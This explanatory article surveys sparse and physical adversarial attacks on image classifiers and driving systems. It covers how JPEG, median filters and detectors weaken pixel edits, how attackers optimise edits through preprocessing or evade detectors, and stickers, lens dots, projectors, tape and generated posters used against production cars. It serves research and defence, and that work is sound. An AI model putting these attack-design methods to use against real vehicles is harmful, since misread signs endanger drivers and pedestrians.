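JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, ranging from a flat tone to a fine chequerboard. The amount of each pattern in a block is called its coefficient. The encoder divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Fine patterns have larger steps because people notice them less, so rounding often removes them.

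Consider a greyscale block in which every pixel is at 128 except for a white one, at 255, in the fourth column of the fourth row. The encoder subtracts 128 from every pixel, which leaves one value of 127 and 63 zeros. The coefficients are:

F(u, v) = 127 × a(u) × a(v)

Here u and v are the horizontal and vertical frequencies, from 0 (flat) to 7 (finest). For this pixel, a(0) is 0.354 and a(u) = ½ cos(7uπ/16) for u from 1 to 7. None of these values is zero, so the single white pixel contributes to all 64 coefficients, and no coefficient is larger than 30.5.

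At quality 50 on the usual scale of 1 to 100, encoders commonly use the example table of step sizes in the JPEG standard. The coefficient for the flat pattern is 15.9 and its step is 16, so it rounds to one step and survives. The coefficient for the finest pattern is 30.5, the largest in the block, but its step is 99, so it rounds to zero. Only 14 of the 64 coefficients survive. When the decoder rebuilds the block from them, the dot and its immediate neighbours look like this:

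| Version | Row above the dot | Row of the dot | Row below the dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 128, 128, 128 | 128, 255, 128 | 128, 128, 128 |
| After compression at quality 50 | 129, 151, 135 | 135, 185, 151 | 123, 170, 135 |

After compression, the dot is 57 levels brighter than its surroundings, down from 127. The pixel below it has gained 42 levels, and pixels elsewhere in the block have changed by up to 22. At quality 95, the quantization steps are about a tenth as large, and the dot decodes to 255. Whether JPEG protects a classifier from such a dot therefore depends heavily on the quality setting.

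JPEG loses more colour detail than brightness detail. It stores one brightness value and two colour values for each pixel, and most encoders then average the colour values over squares of 2 × 2 pixels. Suppose an attacker places a pure yellow pixel (red 255, green 255, blue 0), the colour the search on pathology slides produced most often, on a grey background at 128. After the averaging, and before any coefficient is rounded, the pixel is a pale yellow (red 233, green 233, blue 169), and the three grey pixels in the same square are a dull yellow (red 135, green 135, blue 72). The decoder later rounds every value to a whole number from 0 to 255, which shifts each one by at most half a level.

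*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed compressing images with JPEG before classification because adversarial noise is often invisible and JPEG is designed to discard what people don't notice. This is the usual argument for JPEG as a defence, but it doesn't cover large changes to single pixels. A white dot is easy to notice, so it survives compression better than faint noise of the same total size.

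The published JPEG tests in this area mostly concern dense perturbations or patches, so they are indirect evidence about scattered pixels. One of the most recent, *DRIFT* (2026), tested an adversarial patch against models that control robots. At JPEG quality 75 and above, the patch still succeeded 75–100% of the time on two of the test suites. At about quality 50 to 60 and below, it succeeded at most 12% of the time on three suites.

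Compression also has to come after the edit to weaken it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) studies dense attacks that alter an image after JPEG compression, and argues that compression can then make a classifier easier to fool. The same order occurs when a user edits a JPEG photograph, saves it in a lossless format and uploads it to a service that does not compress it again.

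### Median filters

A service can also remove isolated dots with a median filter, which moves a small window over the picture and replaces each pixel with the middle value in the window. If a 2 × 2 window contains 118, 120, 122 and 255, the filter keeps one of the two middle values, 120 or 122, and the 255 disappears. Averaging the four values would instead give 154 and leave a grey smudge.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tested this filter against two sparse attacks, JSMA and the one by Carlini and Wagner, each with two choices of target label. They also tested a filter that reduces the number of colour levels to 2 for MNIST and 16 per colour channel for the photographs. For each dataset, they started from 100 images the network had labelled correctly. The table shows the network's accuracy on altered and unaltered images.

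| Images | No filter | Fewer colour levels | 2 × 2 median filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 0% | 36–39% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 27–40% | 49–50% | 56–62% |
| MNIST, unaltered | 99.43% | 99.33% | 99.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 7–10% | 85–88% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 0% | 20–23% | 76–84% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.84% | 93.11% | 89.29% |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 38–67% | 85% |
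| ImageNet, unaltered | 69.70% | 68.00% | 65.40% |

Reducing the colour levels was often ineffective because a pixel at full brightness stays that way. The median filter restored most of the labels on photographs, where the Carlini–Wagner attack had altered about 2% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and less than 1% on ImageNet. On MNIST, a larger 3 × 3 window worked better, and 59–82% of the labels were correct.

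The filter also removes real detail, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by four to six percentage points. A service would have to accept that loss on every upload to stop a rare attack. The tests also used an attacker who did not know about the filter.

Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, tried to repair only the suspicious pixels. Their system, AEPecker, looks for colour values below 0.2 or above 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale, ignores large connected areas, and fills in the remaining spots from their surroundings. On CIFAR-10 images that had fooled the network, this raised accuracy from zero to 87.3% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and to 96.1% for JSMA. It had little effect on unaltered images.

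The rule has gaps that an informed attacker could use. To avoid damaging bright skies, it does not flag a high colour value if the other two values are above 0.7, so the repair step leaves a pure white dot in place. The rule also misses edits that stay between 0.2 and 0.8, although these have a smaller effect and the attacker would probably need more of them.

### Designing the edit for the whole process

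An attacker who knows every step can treat the preprocessing and the classifier as one function and search for an upload that fools it. If they also have the weights, they can compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the uploaded pixels instead of the model input. Averaging divides the gradient at each model-input pixel among 239 source pixels, so no single source pixel matters much. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the whole gradient goes to the one source pixel that the software copies.

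JPEG is harder to include in the attack because it rounds coefficients. A tiny change to a coefficient usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Shin and Song replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, which, according to *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), produces perturbations that survive compression. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes the JPEG defence as bypassed entirely. But in the robot experiment in *DRIFT*, including JPEG at quality 50 in the attack raised its success rate only from 2% to 28.7%, still far below the rate without compression.

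The attacker has to optimise the image for the processing steps the service uses. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that images optimised for an approximation of JPEG no longer fooled the classifier when the JPEG step was absent. An outsider can often work out common steps by querying the service, but a website that only accepts or rejects pictures may suspend the account after far fewer attempts.

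A query-based search needs no gradient of the preprocessing, because every score or label already reflects what the service did to the upload. An attacker could run Sparse-RS on a large photograph by editing blocks of about 239 source pixels instead of single pixels. There are still 50,176 positions to choose from, so the search need not take more queries than it does on the model alone, provided the blocks line up with the areas that the resizing software averages. If the attacker edited single pixels instead, most trial edits would change the score too little to be useful.

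The price is mainly in pixels and in freedom to place them:

- **Averaging from 4000 × 3000:** about 239 source pixels for each fully altered pixel of the model input.
- **A 2 × 2 median filter:** bright dots have to come in pairs. If two pixels in a window are at 255, the version of the filter that Xu and colleagues used keeps 255, so two bright dots side by side come out as two bright dots, one above the other.
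- **A 3 × 3 median filter:** at least five of the nine pixels in a window have to be altered. A plus sign made of five bright pixels shrinks to a single dot.
- **JPEG at quality 50:** a solid white block of 8 × 8 pixels survives because it needs only the flat pattern, but it takes 64 pixels. A coloured block needs 16 × 16, or 256 pixels, to be equally safe, since the colour values have half the resolution in each direction.

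A budget of 50 pixels is too small to cover one of these JPEG blocks. But the attacker may not need a full-strength edit, and can look for weaker or irregular patterns that the encoder preserves.

The order of the steps also matters, because compression does more damage after the picture is shrunk than before. An altered block large enough to survive averaging when a 4000 × 3000 pixel picture is shrunk covers more than one JPEG block, so compressing the upload first does little damage. If the service instead shrinks the picture, stores it as a JPEG and classifies the stored copy, each altered block is already a single pixel when the service compresses it, and the attacker has to enlarge the edit again.

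Services can randomize their preprocessing steps. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) proposed cropping and rescaling each picture at random and averaging the predictions, because moving a perturbation often stops it from working. An attacker who repeats each trial ten times to average out the randomness would need 100,000 queries instead of 10,000. Those near-identical uploads would also stand out to a service that monitors queries.

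### Detecting the altered picture

A filter that restores the correct label can also reveal an attack. Xu and colleagues ran the classifier on both the original upload and its filtered versions, and added up the differences between the probabilities:

score = Σ |p(original) − p(filtered)|

Suppose the classifier gives an altered picture of a knife probabilities of 0.05 for "knife" and 0.95 for "spoon", and the filter changes them to 0.90 and 0.10. The score is the sum of the two changes, 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70, close to the maximum of 2. An ordinary picture should keep similar probabilities and score near 0. Xu and colleagues used three filters on photographs and compared the highest score with a threshold of about 1.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet.

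This detector caught 98% to 100% of successful Carlini–Wagner sparse attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 84% to 89% of successful JSMA attacks on CIFAR-10. It also flagged 4.93% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10 and 8.33% from ImageNet. When the researchers lowered the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, the detection rate across all eleven attacks tested, including dense ones, fell from 84.53% to 61.88%.

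AEPecker compares an image directly with its repaired version, using a small network trained to recognise the differences that sparse attacks leave. Zuo and colleagues report detection rates of 97.1% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 99.7% for JSMA on CIFAR-10. A detector trained only on JSMA images still caught 99.4% of the Carlini–Wagner ones, so it had learned something the two attacks share. But both attacks make large changes to isolated pixels, and an attacker who built solid blocks to survive JPEG would leave different traces. Zuo and colleagues also report that the system resisted attacks designed to evade it.

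Detection rates usually fall when the attacker knows the rule. Warren He and colleagues designed an attack on feature squeezing that is meant to produce a wrong label while keeping the probabilities similar before and after filtering. Xu and colleagues ran it as a dense attack on MNIST digits. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 24% when the target was the least likely label. Each digit took about 20 seconds, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary attack.

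Xu and colleagues point out that many of these digits looked obviously suspicious, and that almost none of the attacks succeeded when each pixel could change by at most 0.3. Sparse attacks usually have no such limit, so that result is little reassurance against them. Randomising the filter helped more and lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for three versions of the filter raised it to 46.5%. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) describes a simpler approach, which is to run existing attacks with higher limits than those used to test the detector.

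*USAD*, published in June 2026, reports the most recent test on sparse edits. Its detector compares each window of uploads with a clean reference set. For both, it measures how widely the outputs of the classifier's next-to-last layer spread and how much they change when it adds slight noise to each image. To judge whether the difference between the two sets is larger than chance would produce, it repeatedly pools them, splits them at random and measures the difference again. The threshold allows a false alarm in about 5% of clean windows.

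The researchers used Sparse-PGD to alter between 10 and 100 pixels in CIFAR-10 images, and the detector flagged nearly every window of 50 images. Every image in these windows was adversarial, and Sparse-PGD tried to fool only the classifier, not the detector. The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the detector, but with dense perturbations. That attacker lowered the detection rate from 100% to 81.8% in windows of 10 images, but the rate was 99.8% in windows of 20.

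In a test with dense perturbations, USAD flagged only 35% of windows when a fifth of the 50 images in each were adversarial, and an upload service would usually receive an even smaller share of adversarial images. USAD also detects only that a window differs from the reference set, without identifying which picture is responsible or why, so a sudden increase in a new kind of harmless picture could trigger it.

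This approach is better suited to video because one upload contains many frames. The researchers ran a published sparse attack on 65 short videos and compared 40-frame clips from the altered and clean versions. The detector caught 81.5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms.

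## Road signs and camera lenses: altering what the camera records

An outsider with no access to a car's software can still change what its camera records by marking a sign, putting something on the lens or shining light on the scene. The change has to work from many positions, which an isolated pixel does not. Successful physical attacks mostly use patches, blurs and patterns, which cover far more of the image than the 16 or so colour values that Combey and colleagues changed to fool a traffic-sign classifier with edited files. Stickers on a stop sign fooled laboratory classifiers from most of the distances and angles tested. But when researchers tried three published sticker attacks on four production cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect.

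### Where one pixel falls on a sign

A stop sign is about 75 cm wide. If it fills a 32 × 32 model input, each pixel covers 75 / 32 ≈ 2.3 cm of the sign. To change one pixel completely, an attacker needs a square mark of that size, lined up with the pixel grid. But the grid's position on the sign depends on where the camera is and where the software crops the frame. If the crop shifts by half a pixel (1.2 cm on the sign) both sideways and downwards, the mark straddles four pixels and each gets a quarter of the change, so a black-to-white edit of 255 levels becomes four edits of about 64 levels.

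The viewing angle matters too. From 45 degrees to one side, the sign looks only 53 cm wide. If the software keeps the picture's proportions, each pixel now covers 3.3 cm of the sign's width, and the mark fills at most 71% of a pixel.

Many driving systems search the whole frame with an object detector rather than starting from a cropped sign, so the sign takes up more of the image as the car approaches. The table shows how large the same 2.3 cm mark appears at each distance for a camera with a 60-degree field of view, when the software averages each frame down to 640 pixels across.

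| Distance | Width of the sign | Width of the mark | Largest change to any one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 10 pixels | 0.3 pixels | 27 levels |
| 20 m | 21 pixels | 0.6 pixels | 108 levels |
| 10 m | 42 pixels | 1.3 pixels | 255 levels |
| 5 m | 83 pixels | 2.6 pixels | 255 levels |

At 40 m the mark is a faint smudge, and at 5 m it covers the area of about seven pixels. It is a strong one-pixel edit for only a short part of the approach, and even then it keeps moving across the pixel grid.

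Movement also blurs the mark. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h will pass 3 m to the side of a sign, and each exposure lasts a hundredth of a second. When the sign is 10 m ahead, its image shifts during one exposure by the equivalent of about 4 cm on the sign's surface, or nearly two of the 2.3 cm pixels.

The camera adds errors of its own. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) found in *SLAP*, a study of projector attacks, that consecutive frames of a motionless scene differed slightly because the camera makes its sensor more sensitive in dim light. They had to take the median of ten frames to get a steady reading. Printers add further errors because they cannot reproduce every colour a computer can specify.

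An attack on an image file has to succeed only once, while an attack on a road sign has to keep working as a car's camera records the sign many times. At 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), a car covers the last 30 m to a sign in 2.7 seconds, and a camera running at 20 frames per second takes about 54 pictures in that time. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, expected a car to take a vote over several frames before acting, so an attacker would have to fool the classifier in most of them.

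### Printed and photographed images

The first systematic test of whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being photographed used dense changes. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used Inception-v3's weights to alter ImageNet photographs to fool the model. They printed the altered images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on, in normal indoor light. Software used codes in the corners of each page to find the pictures, straighten them and crop them to their original size.

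The table shows three attacks, each tested on 102 randomly chosen images. The attacks could change any colour value by up to 16 levels out of 255. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labelled correctly again after they were printed and photographed.

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of altered prints | Accuracy on photographs of unaltered prints | Destruction rate |
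|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method (many small steps) | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative method aimed at the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on image files was the least effective after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. The fast method's coarser changes survive better. When the researchers tested only images that had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence as files, the destruction rate for the least-likely-label attack rose to 87.5%, so a confident error on a file did not indicate that the attack would survive.

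These perturbations are not sparse, because they can alter all 89,401 pixels of a 299 × 299 input. The experiment did not test edits to only a few pixels. In separate tests of single distortions, blur, noise and JPEG compression removed up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks' successes, while changes in brightness and contrast removed less than 20%. Blur would probably weaken a sparse edit too, because it spreads an isolated dot over neighbouring pixels.

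An attacker can also include the printer and camera in the search. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a follow-up with six pictures, 113 printouts and a newer phone. The attack computed its loss from the model's predictions on photographs of the prints instead of on the files. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, with limits between 2 and 16 levels. The same images were poor at fooling the model as files, because the researchers had fitted them to one printer and camera. The main obstacle was distortion from the printer, which was not photo-quality.

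### Stickers designed for many views

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a real stop sign to receive the label "Speed Limit 45". An attacker cannot control the background behind a sign, so their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP₂), changes only the sign's surface. It minimises this quantity:

λ × size of (M·δ) + NPS + average over views of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

Here δ is the set of colour changes and M is a mask that is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. Each xᵢ is a photograph of the sign taken from a different distance or angle, or in different light, and Tᵢ moves and tilts the stickers to match the sign in that photograph. J is low when the classifier f returns the desired label y*. The researchers combined real photographs with artificial crops, tilts and changes in brightness, because artificial changes alone can miss physical effects.

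The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer cannot make. For each colour in the design, it multiplies its distances from all the printable colours. If the colour is printable, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero.

A made-up example shows why averaging over views favours patches. Suppose a classifier labels a sign correctly with a margin of 2. Darkening one sensitive pixel lowers the margin by 3, and darkening any other pixel lowers it by 0.1. The sign may shift by up to one pixel in any direction, so a dot aimed at the sensitive pixel can land in nine places, only one of which is the sensitive pixel. The average reduction is (3 + 8 × 0.1) / 9 ≈ 0.42. A 3 × 3 block of dark pixels covers the sensitive pixel in all nine cases and lowers the margin by 3.8 every time.

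The mask makes the design even more compact. The researchers first searched the whole sign for a sparse result by penalising the sum of the absolute changes, much as SparseFool does. They then drew a mask in the shape of graffiti or abstract art over the areas where the changes had gathered, and ran the search again inside it with a different penalty. They used the sparse result to find the sign's weak spots, while the stickers themselves were solid shapes.

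Eykholt and colleagues trained two classifiers. LISA-CNN recognises 17 kinds of US sign and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN uses the German collection, with US stop signs substituted for German ones, and labelled 95.7% correctly. The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m). For the moving tests, the researchers drove towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 m) at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier returned the attacker's chosen label.

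| Change to the sign | Classifier | Chosen label | Stationary views | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | Not tested |
| Abstract black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
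| Poster of a right-turn sign with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | Not tested |

The graffiti stickers worked from 40 feet but failed in five views, four of them from 5 feet away. An attack can therefore stop working as the car gets closer.

The attacker in these tests had the classifiers' weights, and the researchers cropped every image by hand so that the sign was where the sticker design assumed it would be. When they cropped at random but kept most of the sign in the picture, the average success rate fell to 70% for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave some wrong label in 90% of cases, and GTSRB-CNN did so in 100%. The method also worked on other objects. A single sticker made Inception-v3 label a microwave oven as a phone in 90% of views.

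The stickers leave most of the sign untouched, so their L0 count is still limited, but they form visible patches rather than scattered pixels. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) describes stickers over about 5% of the image's pixels as a common setting in this research. That is 51 pixels in a 32 × 32 input and about 2,500 in a 224 × 224 input. The larger figure is 50 times the number of pixels Sparse-RS alters in a photograph of that size. On a 75 cm sign that fills the image, 5% is the area of a 17 cm square.

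Later researchers have looked for less conspicuous places to put the patches. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) moves them to the edge of the sign. In a physical test against GTSRB-CNN, the attack showed some resistance to changes in distance and angle. But the researchers printed the signs on A4 paper, and a sign 21 cm wide seen from 3 m looks the same size as a real one from nearly 11 m. The results therefore cover less of a car's approach than the distances suggest.

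### Dots on a camera lens

A sticker on the lens stays in the same place in every frame, so the attacker doesn't have to account for a mark that moves across the pixel grid. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed small coloured dots on transparent film and fixed the film over a camera. They wanted one sticker to make a classifier mislabel every view of a given object.

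The lens prevents the dot from staying sharp. Light from each point in the scene passes through a broad area of the lens, and a dot blocks only some of it. The dot is also far too close to be in focus. It therefore appears as a soft, see-through patch, which Li and colleagues model like this:

new value = (1 − α) × original value + α × dot colour

α = α_max × exp(−(s² / r²)^β)

Here s is the distance from the dot's centre in pixels, r is its effective radius, α_max is its opacity at the centre and β controls how sharply it fades. The paper uses r = 40, α_max = 0.3 and β = 1 in an illustration. With those values, a dot with a red value of 0.2 over a background of 0.8 produces a red value of 0.62 at the centre and 0.73 at 40 pixels out. At 80 pixels, the red value is within one level of the original.

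An attacker cannot produce a one-pixel edit by printing a smaller dot, however fine the printer. Li and colleagues found that, below a certain size, shrinking the printed dot made its image fainter but no smaller. The dots they printed had a radius of 0.025 inches (0.6 mm) and an effective radius of 40 pixels in the camera's image. On a 224 × 224 model input, a circle of that size covers about 5,000 pixels, or 10% of the image, and its fading edge extends further. Six dots can alter more than half the pixels, so an attack that is sparse on the film is no longer sparse when it reaches the model.

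The researchers photographed 50 dots to learn how they look through the lens, then fixed the size, opacity and fade to match. They then had to choose only the position and colour of each dot. For each dot in turn, they tried all 20,250 combinations of 45 × 45 positions and ten colours and kept the best. They then fine-tuned the positions with gradients from the target model, a ResNet-50, so this method needs white-box access.

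In five videos of 1,000 frames each, taken through six-dot stickers, the classifier returned the attacker's label in 42.7% to 60.5% of frames and the correct label in 19.4% to 33.0%. It labelled a keyboard as a computer mouse in 548 frames and a street sign as a guitar pick in 605. The 49.6% figure in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, which added ten simulated dots to ImageNet pictures of keyboards. Li and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy on the same objects without the sticker. The classifier labelled only 64% of unaltered street signs in ImageNet correctly, so the dots may not have caused some of the errors in the videos.

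To put a sticker on the lens, an attacker has to reach the camera, which is harder than reaching a roadside sign, and the sticker then affects everything the camera sees. Someone with that access could also cover the lens, although the owner would notice that sooner than a few faint blurs. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, lists related ideas, including lens stickers that imitate raindrops and a coloured film held between the camera and the object. A film tints the whole picture, so it is even further from a sparse edit.

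### Projected light

A projector lets an attacker alter a sign from a distance and switch the change off afterwards. Lovisotto and colleagues used one to keep detectors from finding a stop sign and to make classifiers mislabel it.

A projector can only add light to a sign, which limits the available colours. It cannot darken a patch as a black sticker can, and most colours come out reddish on a stop sign. The researchers projected 27 plain colours onto the sign, recorded the results and trained a small neural network to predict the camera's reading for any combination of surface and projected colour. They then used that network and the target model's gradients to search for a pattern, while varying the simulated viewing conditions.

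Daylight is the main obstacle to attacks that use a projector. An ordinary office projector emits about 2,000 lumens, enough to light one square metre at 2,000 lux. That is much brighter than the background light in an office, about 500 lux, but it adds only 11% to the light on a sunny day, about 18,000 lux.

In dimmer conditions, the attack hid the stop sign from a detector in over 99% of frames. The researchers tested two detectors and the two classifiers from the sticker experiments, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Patterns made with the two detectors also worked against Google's Vision service in up to 100% of cases. Training a model on such patterns blocked most attacks but made it less accurate on ordinary scenes.

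The pattern can cover the whole face of the sign, so the perturbation is dense within the sign and its L0 count is not small. This spread also helped the projected patterns evade SentiNet, a defence that looks for one small region with an unusually strong influence on the label, such as a sparse patch. They evaded it over 95% of the time.

Infrared light would be harder for drivers to notice. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that tries to make classifiers misread speed limits or mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Making a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign was hardest, probably because the two look so different. Making it read one speed limit as another was easier, and the best-known test of tape on a real sign aimed for this kind of error.

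### Road markings and tape on Teslas

In March 2019 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, published a study of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the team had root privileges (full control) on the car's Autopilot computer. They used an optimisation algorithm to design adversarial examples for the automatic wipers and lane recognition. An attacker on the street would not have this access but could copy a finished design.

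Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that the team found it difficult to hide a lane line, presumably because Tesla had trained its lane recognition on broken and partly covered lines. Creating a false lane was easier. The team first added three tiny squares to a picture from the car's camera, and the vision module recognised them as a lane with high confidence, according to a passage quoted in Nexa's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot, Tencent Keen Security Lab, 2019-03*. They then put stickers on the road, and the car steered into the lane for oncoming traffic.

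Three small squares may cover few pixels, so this attack is closer to a sparse edit than most physical attacks are. But because the squares worked as road markings, they did not depend on precise values at particular pixels, and the same design could survive some movement of the camera.

Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern", since a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, the South China Morning Post reported. Tesla also said that nothing in the study had ever affected a customer, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot Hack Raises New Self-Driving Car Concerns*. In its first argument, Tesla relies on an attentive driver and does not dispute that the car misread the road. The team had also taken remote control of the steering, but they did so through an ordinary software break-in. A Tesla spokesperson said an update had fixed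 the vulnerability, MIT Technology Review reported.

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used a simpler method. They stuck a 2-inch (5 cm) strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign, lengthening the middle bar of the 3. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X read the sign as 85 mph and began to accelerate under cruise control. In a video description reproduced by InsideEVs, McAfee describes the attack as black-box, meaning it was carried out without access to the model's internals.

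At 2.3 cm per pixel, the tape would be about two pixels long and one pixel high. Of the edits in these experiments, it comes closest to a sparse edit that fooled a product. It worked by making one digit look more like another. The altered 3 keeps its shape from any distance at which the digits are legible, so moving the camera doesn't undo the effect.

Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* reports that the tape worked only on Teslas with an older camera system, Mobileye's EyeQ3, and only when traffic-aware cruise control was on. It did not work on a newer Mobileye camera. The newest Teslas at the time no longer used Mobileye's technology and did not appear to read speed-limit signs.

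McAfee told Tesla about the problem in September 2019. Tesla acknowledged the research but announced no plans to fix the existing cars, according to CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*. A Mobileye spokesperson replied that the changes to the sign could cause confusion, but MIT Technology Review wrote that a passing driver would almost never notice the change.

### Sticker attacks on four production cars

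Eykholt and colleagues gave their classifiers cropped images of signs, so the attack only had to change the label. A detector examines many overlapping regions of a scene, at several scales, and decides whether each contains a sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply to the sticker experiments, reports that the signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues then adapted RP₂ to attack detectors, and other groups developed similar methods.

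Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars that people buy. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the US. They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector: SIB, FTE and the detector version of RP₂. Because the carmakers' recognition models are secret, they designed each attack on two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars.

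The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph limit signs, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two public detectors, there were 30 combinations. For each combination, the researchers drove the car towards the sign three times, starting about 50 m away and travelling at 5 mph.

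Every car recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign, each in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. Both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between laboratory models. On the vulnerable car, though, the attacks did better than the original results would suggest, since RP₂ had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests.

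The stickers' limited transfer is one explanation, but the researchers also found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed its position, however long that took. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still reacted as if the sign were there.

A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. Suppose there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. If the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is:

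p^m

With p = 0.8 and m = 5, this is 33%. An attack reported to succeed in 80% of frames could therefore still leave two cars in three detecting the sign. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula that also accounts for speed and distance. They used outdoor measurements of the three attacks against the detectors those attacks were designed for.

| Hiding attack, with the model's weights | Average success per frame | Estimated chance of hiding the sign throughout |
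|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ succeeded in almost every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, so a car would nearly always detect the sign before reaching it.

These estimates are probably too low, because failures in neighbouring frames tend to be correlated and the formula treats them as independent. Memory also cannot explain all of the results on the four cars. The one car with no such memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that RP₂ and SIB fooled did have it. The low test speed may also have contributed to the attacks' failures. At 5 miles per hour a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour, so it has many more chances to detect the sign.

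The study did not test attacks that make a car read one sign as another, such as the original stop-sign stickers or McAfee's tape. Whether these attacks succeed depends on how the car handles conflicting readings. If it keeps its first reading, the altered sign has to fool it at long range, where small marks are faintest. If it replaces an earlier speed-limit reading with a later one, the attack has to work at close range, where most of the graffiti stickers' failures occurred.

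### Making a car see a sign that is not there

Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign, because one detection is enough. With the same assumptions as before, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^m

If p is 0.5 and m is 5, an attacker creating a false sign succeeds 97% of the time, while an attacker hiding a real sign succeeds 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimated that, when transferred to other laboratory detectors, SIB's attack for creating a false stop sign would succeed 64.2% of the time and its hiding attack 12.4% of the time.

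Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, took this approach with an image generator, a model that produces pictures from text descriptions. Their method, DiffSign, makes posters that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a detector identifies as a stop sign or a speed limit sign. The attacker could put one on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt without touching a real sign.

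DiffSign succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average, across different distances, angles, lighting and signs. It succeeded 97% of the time against the sign-recognition systems of two production vehicles from leading brands, without access to their models. In a driving simulation, the false signs triggered an unnecessary emergency stop every time. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the result suggests that the failure of the hiding stickers is weak evidence that other physical attacks on cars would fail.

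DiffSign designs the whole poster, so there is no original image against which to count altered pixels. Ma and colleagues argue that adjusting individual pixels overfits an attack to the model used to design it and produces suspicious-looking noise. Their attack transfers better to other models because it uses larger features, such as shapes and colours, that several models associate with a sign.

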